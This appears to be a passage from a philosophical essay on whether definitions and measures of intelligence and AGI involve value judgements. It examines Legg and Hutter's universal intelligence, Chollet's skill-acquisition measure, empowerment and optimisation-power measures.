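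Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' plainest example is OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Following earlier critics, they say that this definition assumes other kinds of work are less valuable. That is a little too strong, since a company can measure paid work without thinking less of other work. But the definition does exclude some work based on what people pay for. If wages are the measure, reading a bedtime story counts as work when a nanny does it but not when a father does, though the skill is the same.

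Other definitions go further in this direction. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which a machine must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly set the threshold for AGI at more than $100 billion in profits generated by OpenAI's systems. Such a threshold may suit a contract, but it doesn't describe an ability, since a mediocre system with a monopoly could pass it.

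"Levels of AGI", a 2023 framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, does not require AGI to perform physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this puzzling, because physical tasks are no harder to test than mental ones. For example, Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, once suggested testing a machine by sending it into an unfamiliar American home to make a cup of coffee. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that ranking mental tasks above physical ones is a value judgement.

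"Intelligent" could be a term of praise, but there is also a descriptive reason to leave physical tasks out of its definition. After his stroke, Jean-Dominique Bauby could move one eyelid, and nobody thinks the stroke made his memoir less intelligent. Someone who excludes physical tasks for that reason is following the ordinary use of the word. But making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is only partly physical. A machine must also guess where people keep the filters and notice that the jug is cracked, and a definition that excludes the whole task leaves out these abilities too.

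*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses the well-educated adult as its standard and takes its list of abilities from psychologists' theories of human intelligence. It scores systems on ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, vision and speed, and gives each a weight of ten per cent. Even with equal weights, how much memory counts depends on how the abilities are divided. Three of the ten concern memory (working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval), so it makes up thirty per cent of the total. If those three were merged into one and the weights kept equal, memory would make up 12.5 per cent.

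Adding up the scores also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reports that Hendrycks and colleagues found a "jagged" profile in the AI systems of the time, which were strong on knowledge and very weak at storing long-term memories. A machine that could store no long-term memories would still score ninety if it were perfect at everything else. If the total were the lowest of the ten scores instead of their sum, the same machine would get zero. People will prefer the sum if they see memory as one talent among many, but may prefer the minimum if they think nobody can hold a job or a friendship without it.

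These choices can change the verdict on whether AGI exists. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and judged it by several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The systems met definitions based on task performance, but not those based on a profile of human abilities or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The economic definitions could not be applied without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the exact results depend on one person's reading. Still, testing the systems again could not settle such a dispute, because the parties accept the same test results.

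### Replacing the word

Scientists have an obvious way out of this, which is to stop arguing about a loaded everyday word and put a precise one in its place. Rudolf Carnap called the procedure explication, and Chen applies it to intelligence. Everyday speech once counted whales and seals as fish. Zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one, which Carnap called *piscis*, and got a great deal more biology out of it. Carnap thought it made no good sense to ask whether such a replacement is correct. One should ask how satisfactory it is, by four criteria:

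- it should be *similar* enough to the old concept to take its place in most cases;
- it should be *exact*;
- it should be *fruitful*, meaning that it helps scientists to state general laws;
- it should be *simple*.

Explication can remove the praise from a word. Even "good" can become a technical description. Hare noticed that "a good effluent" is used this way in sewage disposal manuals, where it expresses no admiration for the effluent. If "good" can stop expressing praise, "intelligent" presumably can too.

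*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* sets conditions that concern how a system is organised, such as whether it keeps a single shared representation of what it sees and hears, or whether it can revise what it knows without retraining. The paper states that whether a system meets these conditions doesn't depend on whether one approves of the result. That seems right, and it holds even for someone who thinks such a machine would be a disaster.

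The conditions don't explain why these features, out of all the features a machine might have, should be called intelligence. The authors say they stipulated this definition because it has consequences for design and because people can assess it. They kept the flattering name because the contrast with mimicry is the point of their argument. If they had called it "five-part architecture" instead, the conditions would describe the same machines, but far fewer people would feel that a system lacked something if it didn't meet the conditions.

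Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li doubt that even an exact technical term removes values. Some psychologists propose to study only the general factor, a statistical summary of people's tendency to do well or badly across many tests, and to leave "intelligence" to ordinary speech. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that researchers still have to decide which findings matter, and that schools and hospitals still act on the scores. Carnap's first criterion, that a replacement concept must cover most of what people already called intelligent, raises a similar worry. If people used the word for what they admired, the new concept will still cover much of what they admired.

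Researchers can adopt a category shaped by other people's attitudes without sharing those attitudes, though. Gardeners, for example, decide which plants are weeds by disliking them. A botanist can take the gardeners' list, find that most of the plants on it grow fast and seed heavily, and study those traits without liking or disliking the plants. Gardeners who wanted different things would have made a different list, but that doesn't affect whether the botanist's claims about the seeds are true.

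### What kind of value judgement?

Someone still has to choose which concept to make precise. The data don't determine that choice, so it reflects what somebody cares about, and in that broad sense it is a value judgement. The values involved need not be moral. Philosophers of science call exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity epistemic values, meaning values that concern the pursuit of knowledge. A mathematician who prefers one definition because it leads to more theorems is relying on values of this kind and probably no others.

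Carnap's criteria can also conflict, and there is no fixed rule for weighing them against each other. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, they gave up some similarity to the everyday concept in return for fruitfulness. How much similarity to give up for intelligence depends on what the new concept is for. Chen wants to compare people with machines, partly for research and partly to help with decisions and public understanding. Aguilera Briones also draws on Carnap, but wants a definition that governments can use as a public standard, and therefore cares about who wrote it, who profits from it and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones admits that these criteria are not neutral. Two people could follow Carnap's method faithfully and reach different definitions because they wanted them for different purposes.

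Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept the distinction between ethical and epistemic values. They think ethical values should help decide which tasks go into a test and what counts as evidence that it works, and that researchers should then judge the results by epistemic values alone. Their main reason is the harm that mistakes can do. A wrong score that wastes an afternoon in a laboratory can deprive a child of an education when a school relies on it, and whoever sets the pass mark has to decide which errors are worse.

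That argument is convincing wherever people act on the scores, and it makes the ethical part of the choice depend on how the scores are used. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first intelligence test in 1905 to pick out pupils who had difficulty learning. Later in the century, British schools used intelligence tests to decide which children would get a longer and more academic education. If a child solved the same puzzle equally well for both purposes, an examiner would have to give the same mark each time, even if they approved of one purpose and hated the other.

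## Does a mathematical measure over all environments avoid choosing values?

An examiner who picks twenty puzzles has decided that those twenty matter. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid that decision by defining universal intelligence as a weighted average of an agent's performance over every environment that a computer program can describe. The average covers both chess and the club's reversed chess, so no goal is included merely because the measurer admires it.

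There is a good case that it does. Legg and Hutter argue that the content of an ordinary intelligence test depends on the culture, values and theories of its makers, and that even a broad test covers only abilities that people consider important in humans. Computability, by contrast, does not seem to be the product of any one culture, since the general models of computation that mathematicians have proposed all turned out to compute the same things. If a Kpelle farmer and an American psychologist disagree about whether the knife goes with the orange, the measure can include both ways of sorting.

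### The formula

An environment can be as small as Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game, in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The agent earns a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If they are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

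Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent's policy, which may choose actions with some randomness.
- μ is an environment, which gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
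- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on something, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. It is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it, so an environment that needs twenty bits has about a thousandth of the weight of one that needs ten.

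An agent must do well in many environments to score highly. Chess is a single environment with a fairly long description, so playing it superbly adds little to Deep Blue's score. Legg and Hutter conclude that a crude learner, which keeps a table of which actions have brought the most reward after each observation, would outscore Deep Blue. Nobody can calculate the exact scores, because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment, so the formula serves as a definition of intelligence rather than a practical test.

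### Where a standard enters

The most obvious place is the reward, since without it the formula would have nothing to add up. Legg and Hutter admit that a reward is strictly an interpretation of the environment's state, and that the universe has no notion of reward for particular agents. A more accurate model, they say, would have a separate goal system that watches the environment and issues the rewards. They fold this system into the environment for convenience. So the measure favours no single goal, but every environment in it comes with one. (Some other measures name no goal at all.)

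Which agent does better also depends on the weight given to later rewards. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another averages 0.2 over eighty rounds of experimenting and then earns 1.0 in every round. After a hundred rounds, the first has a total of 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640 and leads from then on.

The usual solution is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward k rounds away by γ^k. With γ at 0.95, a reward a hundred rounds away keeps less than one per cent of its value. Legg and Hutter did not want their definition to depend on a number that somebody had to choose, so they admitted only environments with a limited total reward. The rewards in the Two Coins Game then have to shrink as the game goes on. One version might halve the prize every round and another might reduce it very slowly. Both belong to E, and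 their weights depend on the lengths of their programs. The environments and their weights now set the preference about timing that γ would otherwise have set.

The third standard is the weight on simple environments. The weights can't all be equal, because E is infinite and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter justify their choice by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but a test would mark 58 wrong. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for applying Occam's razor.

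Legg and Hutter acknowledge that reasoning well is not the same as succeeding. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. The player does not know that saying yes to the thirteenth note means being shot. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no to that note and survive, but Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer.

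The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely, and they think people differ enormously over what "simple" means. This objection is strong if the weights are meant to be probabilities. It is weaker if the weights only reflect what a good reasoner should handle first, but then they are openly a standard for good reasoning.

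### Two environments and three agents

As with the two chess programs, the weights can determine which agent ranks highest. Suppose there are only two environments and three agents.

| Agent | First environment | Second environment | Average with equal weights | Average with ⅔ on the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.90 |

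If w is the weight on the first environment, A's average is 0.2 + 0.7w and B's is 0.7 − 0.2w, so A leads once w is more than 5/9. In Legg and Hutter's scheme, the weights come from program lengths. If the two environments have equally long programs, their weights are equal and B leads, but if the first program is one bit shorter, the first environment gets twice the weight of the second and A leads.

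A weighted average is also only one way to combine the scores, and Dominitz and Manski describe two others. The maximin rule picks the option with the highest worst score, which is B (0.5 against 0.2). The minimax-regret rule compares each option with the best one available in each environment and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In a choice between A and B, this is also B, whose largest shortfall is 0.4 against A's 0.5. According to Dominitz and Manski, none of these rules counts as more intelligent than the others in decision theory. Two people could therefore accept every score in the table and still disagree about whether A or B is better.

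They can't disagree about C in this way, because C does better than both rivals in both environments and so scores higher under any weights. The choice of weights matters less as one system leads on more tasks. Suppose a system leads its rival by 0.1 on ninety-nine tasks and trails by 0.5 on the hundredth. The rival scores higher overall only if that last task gets more than a sixth of the total weight, and most people would want a reason for weighting it so heavily.

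C's lead still depends on a standard for what counts as doing well in each task. If someone reverses the scores, as the club did with chess, C comes last in both environments.

No agent can be in C's position over *all* computable environments either. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They take a point at which B and C would act differently and define an environment that leads to that point, then gives the maximum reward forever after B's choice and no reward forever after any other. B beats C there. An ordinary set of tasks is unlikely to include an environment so favorable to B, but the full set E includes it, and only the weights can make it unimportant.

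Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, tries to avoid numerical weights by treating environments as voters. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents scores higher in it. With finitely many voters, a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that any voting rule meeting two modest conditions makes one voter a dictator. A single environment would be a bad dictator, because any agent's score in it can be matched by another agent that ignores its observations and follows a memorised list of actions.

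With infinitely many environments, rules without a dictator exist. Each corresponds to a free ultrafilter, which specifies which sets of environments are enough to decide a comparison. But there are many free ultrafilters, and nobody can write one out explicitly. If A wins in infinitely many environments and B wins in the infinitely many others, some of these rules rank A higher and others rank B higher, so someone still has to choose the rule.

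### No free lunch

If the number of possible problems is finite, a measurer can be strictly impartial by giving them all the same weight. David Wolpert and William Macready analyzed this case for search problems in their 1997 "no free lunch" theorems. In these problems, there are finitely many places to look, each holding one of finitely many values. A search method checks one place at a time, using what it has found so far to decide where to look next.

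The main theorem says that any two search methods perform equally well on average, under these assumptions:

- the average covers every possible assignment of values to places, with equal weight on each;
- a method never checks the same place twice, or repeat checks cost nothing;
- performance depends only on the values found, and not on computing time.

Take three boxes, each of which contains either a prize or nothing. There are eight possible arrangements. One person opens the first box and then the second. Another opens the first box and, if it is empty, goes to the third. Each finds a prize within two openings in exactly six of the eight arrangements. No cleverer plan does better, because with all arrangements weighted equally, an open box gives no information about a closed one. (A further theorem covers problems that change during the search, again by averaging over all the ways in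 which they could change.)

Legg and Hutter report that Bruce Edmonds, among others, has used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. They reply that it doesn't apply, because their weights are not equal. That is correct, but it also shows how much their measure depends on the weights. In the cases that Wolpert and Macready describe, all competitors tie if the measurer favours no problem over another. A ranking requires some assumption about which problems are likely or important.

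The assumption can be as mild as the belief that the world contains patterns and that experience is some guide to the future. Most people believe this, and it is hardly a moral commitment. But many sets of weights are consistent with that belief, and they can rank agents differently.

### The dogmatic prior

Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Mathematicians usually regard this as minor. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed program, so changing machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, fixes one reference machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the normal practice in the field, which is to prove only theorems that hold for every choice of machine.

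This works well for prediction, where a change of machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter show that it fails for agents that act. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, which always takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all computable environments. AIXI gets the highest possible universal intelligence if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. (No computer could run it.) Leike and Hutter's main construction, the "dogmatic prior", makes AIXI imitate almost any policy:

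1. Choose any computable policy, such as doing nothing.
2. Take an ordinary weighted mixture of all environments, ξ. Define a new environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. The first time the agent departs from it, ν pays zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell.
3. Choose a small number ε, say 0.01, and form the new mixture ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. Every computable environment still has some weight in ξ′, so it is as legitimate a universal mixture as ξ.
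4. Give AIXI the new mixture. While it follows the policy, ν and ξ produce the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative weights, which are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).
5. Compare the options. Departing from the policy is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099, because ν would pay nothing and ξ can pay at most 1. Following it is worth whatever the policy would earn under ξ, say 0.2.

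AIXI therefore does nothing for as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. Its belief that doing anything else leads to hell may be false, but it could find this out only by trying. Similarly, someone who never leaves their village because they believe leaving means certain death can't discover whether they are wrong.

If the chosen policy scores very badly on the original reference machine, an AIXI with the dogmatic prior copies it and scores close to the minimum. If the measurer also adopts the dogmatic mixture, any chosen policy scores close to the maximum, even one that does nothing. A measurer can also leave AIXI unchanged and put nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's usual first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum forever. AIXI then scores almost nothing.

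Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective". "Relative" seems more accurate, because once someone has fixed the reference machine, an agent's score no longer depends on anyone's opinion. Their theorems also show only that bad machines exist, not that the machines people would normally choose are bad. In 2007, Legg and Hutter listed objectivity among the measure's virtues, but conceded that changing the machine can change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple, but did not prove it.

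Some guarantees avoid the problem. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that an agent using Thompson sampling eventually does as well as the best policy could from then on. Such an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. But the guarantee ignores any reward the agent has already lost the chance to earn. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can satisfy a similar long-run guarantee by falling into a trap where every action yields little reward, because the best policy would do no better there.

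### The search for a natural machine

Contrived machines are hard to exclude because it is hard to say which machines are contrived. One proposal is to accept a machine only if it and some trusted machine can simulate each other with short programs. The dogmatic machine does well on half of this test, since with ε at 0.01 it needs at most seven extra bits to simulate the ordinary machine. The length of the program needed for the reverse simulation depends partly on how complicated the chosen policy is, and a policy of doing nothing is simple. The proposal also requires a trusted machine to start from, so it assumes a solution to the problem of finding one.

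Markus Müller tried in 2010 to avoid that circle by using how easily machines simulate one another to determine which ones are natural. He imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with easier simulations more likely, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over the machines, but none exists.

Averaging over all the machines doesn't help either. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that mixtures of the priors of all universal machines form exactly the same class as the priors of single machines. Averaging still requires choosing how much weight each machine gets, and that choice is as free as the choice of a single machine.

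Alexander and Hutter propose, more modestly, that an environment and its mirror image, in which every reward has the opposite sign, should have equally long programs. They show how to convert any reference machine to meet this condition by starting each program with a keyword that determines whether the machine reverses the rewards. On such a machine, an agent that ignores rewards scores zero, because its score in each environment cancels its score in the mirror image. An agent that does nothing therefore can't outrank one with a positive score.

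Stockfish and WorstFish would also both score zero, since neither changes its play when the rewards change. An agent that worked out from the rewards which game it was in could outscore both. Alexander and Hutter therefore remove the bias towards winning over losing, but they keep the standard that an agent should respond to rewards. Much of the original machine's bias can also survive. If the original machine favoured chess over poker, the converted machine will favour chess and reversed chess over both versions of poker. Alexander and Hutter suggest that this could even be useful, because someone measuring chess intelligence could choose a machine on which chess environments are easy to program.

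Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives up on a neutral reference machine and uses language models instead. The test asks an AI system to continue a sequence, such as Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. The rule "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" would need a very long program on a bare Turing machine but is short for a language model that has learned geography. The reference machine sets the difficulty of each question rather than its weight in an average. Difficulty depends on how improbable a hint the reference model needs to continue the sequence, and on how long the model then takes.

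Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve AI systems and repeated the analysis with three small reference models. One comparison ranks the systems by the difficulty at which their estimated accuracy falls to two thirds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol leads with two of the reference models, in one case by 129 bits to 116 over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. With the third, Claude Fable leads by 130 to 125. The set of approved questions also varied with the reference model, from 32 to 51 questions, so the change of leader may be partly due to the questions. The two weakest systems come last with all three reference models. As the example of A, B and C suggests, the choice of machine affects close contests much more than lopsided ones.

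### A convention that decides the winner

A choice can affect a ranking without being a moral choice. Under the 1984 scoring tables, the decathletes Daley Thompson and Jürgen Hingsen both had a best of 8,798 points. New tables in 1985 rescored the same performances at 8,847 points for Thompson and 8,832 for Hingsen, which made Thompson the sole world record holder. The officials had to decide how many points a long jump was worth compared with a 1,500-metre run. They may have had good or bad reasons, but people can use the tables without thinking that jumping is morally better than running.

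Choosing a reference machine seems to be a decision of this kind. Simplicity is an epistemic value, and a convention for measuring it doesn't imply anything about how people should live. Barack and Jaegle raise a different objection, that performance across all environments is just another specific task.

Hernández-Orallo's version is more open to the charge of cultural bias. Its questions are in English and, as Hernández-Orallo acknowledges, Western culture dominates them. The kings and queens of England are an easy sequence for a model trained on English text, while the items that a Kpelle elder would list as town things or forest things might be a hard one. Hernández-Orallo notes that other languages and cultures could supply different models. A bare Turing machine doesn't have this bias, but people also have no reason to care about what counts as simple on it.

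## Can intelligence be separated from any particular goal?

Legg and Hutter include all computable goals and then have to weight them. Other researchers leave out particular goals and measure something that helps with almost any goal, such as learning fast, predicting well or keeping options open. If one of these turned out to be what people mean by intelligence, researchers could measure it without first deciding what counts as success.

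### Learning and predicting

Stockfish plays superb chess, but it can't pick up draughts by playing a few games. For the AI researcher François Chollet, that is a reason not to call it intelligent. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet treats skill as a product of intelligence and defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The formula, for a chosen set of tasks, is

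intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ P(C) × difficulty / (priors + experience)], where the sum covers every course of training C that brings the system up to the required skill.

- θ is the required skill, the level at which the system has solved the task.
- ω is the value of reaching that level.
- P(C) is the probability of that course of training.
- *Difficulty* runs from 0 to 1. It measures how much of the solution goes beyond what the system started with and what it needed for the training examples.
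- *Priors* measure how much of the solution the system had built in, and *experience* measures how much new, relevant information the training gave it.

Suppose two systems learn a card game of difficulty 0.6. Both start with priors of 0.1, but the first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.5. The last fraction, difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience, is 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the first and 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the second, so the first is twice as intelligent at this task. Stockfish would score close to zero at chess, because it already has the solution and has nothing left to work out.

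A fast learner would do well at both ordinary chess and the club's reversed game, so the measure doesn't favour either result. But each task in Chollet's scheme comes with a scoring function, and someone has to choose θ and ω. Chollet acknowledges that the formula's weights represent "the subjective value we place on achieving sufficient skill". A measurer interested in human-like intelligence would give no weight to tasks that don't matter in human life, and one who gave weight only to board games would be measuring how fast systems learn them. Chollet offers the definition as a useful one for research, not as the only correct one.

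Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning also leaves out some of what people ordinarily mean by the word. A retired judge may be slow to learn a new card game and still give shrewd advice about a quarrel between neighbours. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, describes efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion reduces to it. Aguilera Briones has the more practical worry that the ARC-AGI tests, which apply Chollet's definition using abstract puzzles, may only measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

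Prediction seems to require fewer choices. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and it happens, an ideal code based on that forecast needs log₂(1/p) bits to record it. Someone who thought rain 80 per cent likely needs about 0.32 bits to record a wet day, while someone who thought it 50 per cent likely needs one bit. Better predictions therefore allow shorter records, which is why some researchers equate intelligence with compression. The standard is accuracy, which a forecaster can meet without caring whether it rains.

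But this standard treats all bits alike. Predicting the exact shape of every cloud would save far more bits than predicting whether the bridge ahead will hold. Yet few people would call someone who predicts the clouds but drives onto a failing bridge more intelligent than someone who predicts that the bridge will fail. Giving the bridge more weight requires a judgment about what matters.

Compressing past data can also differ from predicting future data. In one of Chollet's examples, a program learns that the number −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The next number is −0.1, and its label is "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet chose the numbers for this purpose, and a different third number could have favoured the short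 rule. Still, the example supports the general claim that preparing for surprises means keeping information that looks useless at the time.

### Keeping options open

In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open, apparently because a corkscrew adds to what they could do.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, turn this idea into a measure called empowerment. They observe that sugar around a bacterium, social status in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account all give their owners more options. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent could send from its actions to its own later sensations by way of the environment:

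empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's sequence of actions, S is what it senses afterwards, I is the information that each carries about the other, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has one definite outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Suppose an agent in a maze can stay still or move one square in any of four directions. In an open space, it can be in five possible positions after one step, so its empowerment is 2.3 bits. At the end of a corridor, it can only stay or go back, so its empowerment is one bit.

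Klyubin and colleagues apply empowerment to a standard problem in control theory, a pole hinged to the top of a moving cart, without telling the system to keep the pole upright. Salge and colleagues list pole balancing among the problems that agents have solved by seeking high empowerment.

The empowerment formula contains no goal, so high empowerment can be useless. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot that can help a person in either of two ways. The person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it.

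- The robot can block all four goals and let the person play with a board of seven switches. At each step the person flips one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
- Or it can freeze the switches and let the person reach any of the goals at the first, second or third step, or not at all. That makes 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits.

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switchboard, though it prevents the person from getting anything they want.

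Physics supplies a similar proposal. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) define a force that pushes a system towards states from which its future could unfold in the most varied ways:

F = T_c × ∇S_c(X, τ)

S_c is the entropy, or diversity, of the paths that the system might follow from state X during a period τ. ∇ gives the direction in which this diversity increases fastest, and T_c sets the strength of the force. In their simulations, the force moved a particle to the middle of a box and made a cart swing a hanging pole upright. A disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc inside. Two other discs pulled both ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach. Wissner-Gross told Live Science, in *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*, that the system does not need an explicitly specified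 goal.

Kappen (2013) argues in *Comment* that the formula can't explain the simpler results. If time advances in steps and random noise is equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount to the diversity of future paths wherever the system starts, so the total has no slope and the force is zero. According to Kappen, the walls of the box make no difference, because the particle bounces off them elastically. If time is continuous, the entropy becomes infinite, and repairing the definition would require comparing the system with a reference motion that Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify. Kappen allows that the tool and string puzzles might work if part of the system were hidden, but notes that the original paper doesn't mention this condition. These objections give reason to doubt that the formula, as published, produces the behaviour reported in the paper.

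Suppose that it does. The force then seems as free of values as gravity, since a physicist can calculate which way it points without thinking that varied futures are good. Someone still has to choose τ, T_c and the parts of the system that the force acts on, but physicists make choices like these all the time. The idea of success enters when someone describes the result as solving a puzzle. Wissner-Gross and Freer modelled the tube and the string on tests for chimpanzees, crows and elephants, in which the experimenters had decided that the goal was to get the object.

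Neither quantity is what people mean by intelligence. Klyubin and colleagues calculate empowerment by ignoring what the agent does and studying the "empty shell" left after they remove its controller. A grandmaster and a beginner facing the same chess position have the same legal moves, and so the same options within the game. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats empowerment as a property of the link between an agent and its environment.

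One could instead call an agent intelligent if it is good at *getting into* positions with many options. That is closer to the ordinary idea of intelligence, but it measures success by the number of options, which is often a bad standard. Having many moves helps a chess player win, but checkmate ends the game and leaves no moves, so a player who valued options above everything would never deliver it. Salge and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that an agent that seeks empowerment won't seek a goal that offers few options.

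*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar division explicit. It defines intelligence as the physical work a system does on its surroundings per unit of information it irreversibly processes, whatever the work is for. To judge intelligence at a particular task, it adds a second measure that counts only work that serves the goal.

### Getting what one wants

In his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, measures an agent's success against a goal but allows the goal to be anything. His measure requires a ranking of possible outcomes and a way of counting them. An agent's optimisation power is the base-2 logarithm of one over the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one it achieved. An agent whose outcome is in the top thousandth has about ten bits of optimisation power.

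The program WorstFish always plays the move that Stockfish ranks lowest, and its score in bits depends on which ranking is used. Suppose it has 32 legal moves and each counts as one outcome. By the ordinary ranking, all 32 moves are at least as good as the one it plays, so it scores log₂(32/32) = 0 bits. If the ranking is reversed, only the move it plays is that good, so it scores log₂(32/1) = 5 bits.

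Yudkowsky uses the agent's own preferences, which is a natural choice but not always an easy one to apply. If an observer may attribute any preferences to a system, a dropped stone counts as a powerful optimiser. The observer can say that it preferred the one spot in a million where it landed, which gives it a score of twenty bits. Inferring what a system wants from what it does is a separate problem. Counting outcomes also requires deciding which differences matter. Two omelettes that differ only in the position of the grains of salt might count as one outcome or two.

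Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel review several measures of this kind in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Their general setup includes preferences over outcomes and a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. They hoped for a theory of optimisation as general as Claude Shannon's theory of information, which measures every message in bits. Their sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, presents evidence against that hope.

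Jessica Taylor, who writes about the theory of agents, also wants to avoid judging an agent by somebody else's goal. She points out that it would be silly to call a paperclip-making machine stupid because it makes few staples. Legg and Hutter's measure has a related fault, since it scores agents by reward and an agent might be very effective at pursuing something else. But a very capable paperclip maker and a very capable staple maker would have a lot in common. Both would need energy, and both might learn to extract it from stars. Such things are useful for almost any purpose, and writers on AI call them convergent instrumental goals. Taylor roughly defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to obtain them.

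This definition works well for ambitious agents but badly for modest ones, such as a hermit who wants only to write a few perfect poems and needs little energy to do so. Taylor mentions an extreme case, an agent whose goal is to die as fast as possible. However cleverly it pursued that goal, it would acquire few useful means and get a low score. The definition therefore has a standard of success, the acquisition of useful means. It also needs some way of counting goals to determine what is useful for *most* of them. If the list contained as many hermits' goals as industrialists', energy might not rank near the top.

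### Making more of the same

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence in terms of similarity rather than success, as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more examples of it. A horse and a car look nothing alike, but both transport people, so by this definition a system that is given a horse and produces a car has shown some intelligence about transport.

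The formal version uses a set of judges F, who may be people or programs. Each judge f gives every item a score between 0 and 1, and a rule σ combines a judge's scores for a whole collection. If S is the original collection and S′ is the new one, the definition takes the largest gap that any judge finds:

Δ = max over f in F of | σ(scores of S) − σ(scores of S′) |

The system is ε-intelligent about the concept if Δ is no bigger than a tolerance ε. For example, ChatGPT is intelligent about the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli if judges can hardly tell its imitations from real Ghibli pictures. Intelligence in this sense is local, meaning that a system can be intelligent about one concept without being intelligent about others. Ng cites an experiment in which pigeons learned in 15 to 30 days to classify slides of breast tissue with up to 95 per cent accuracy. Although they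 couldn't write a computer program, those pigeons were intelligent about the slides.

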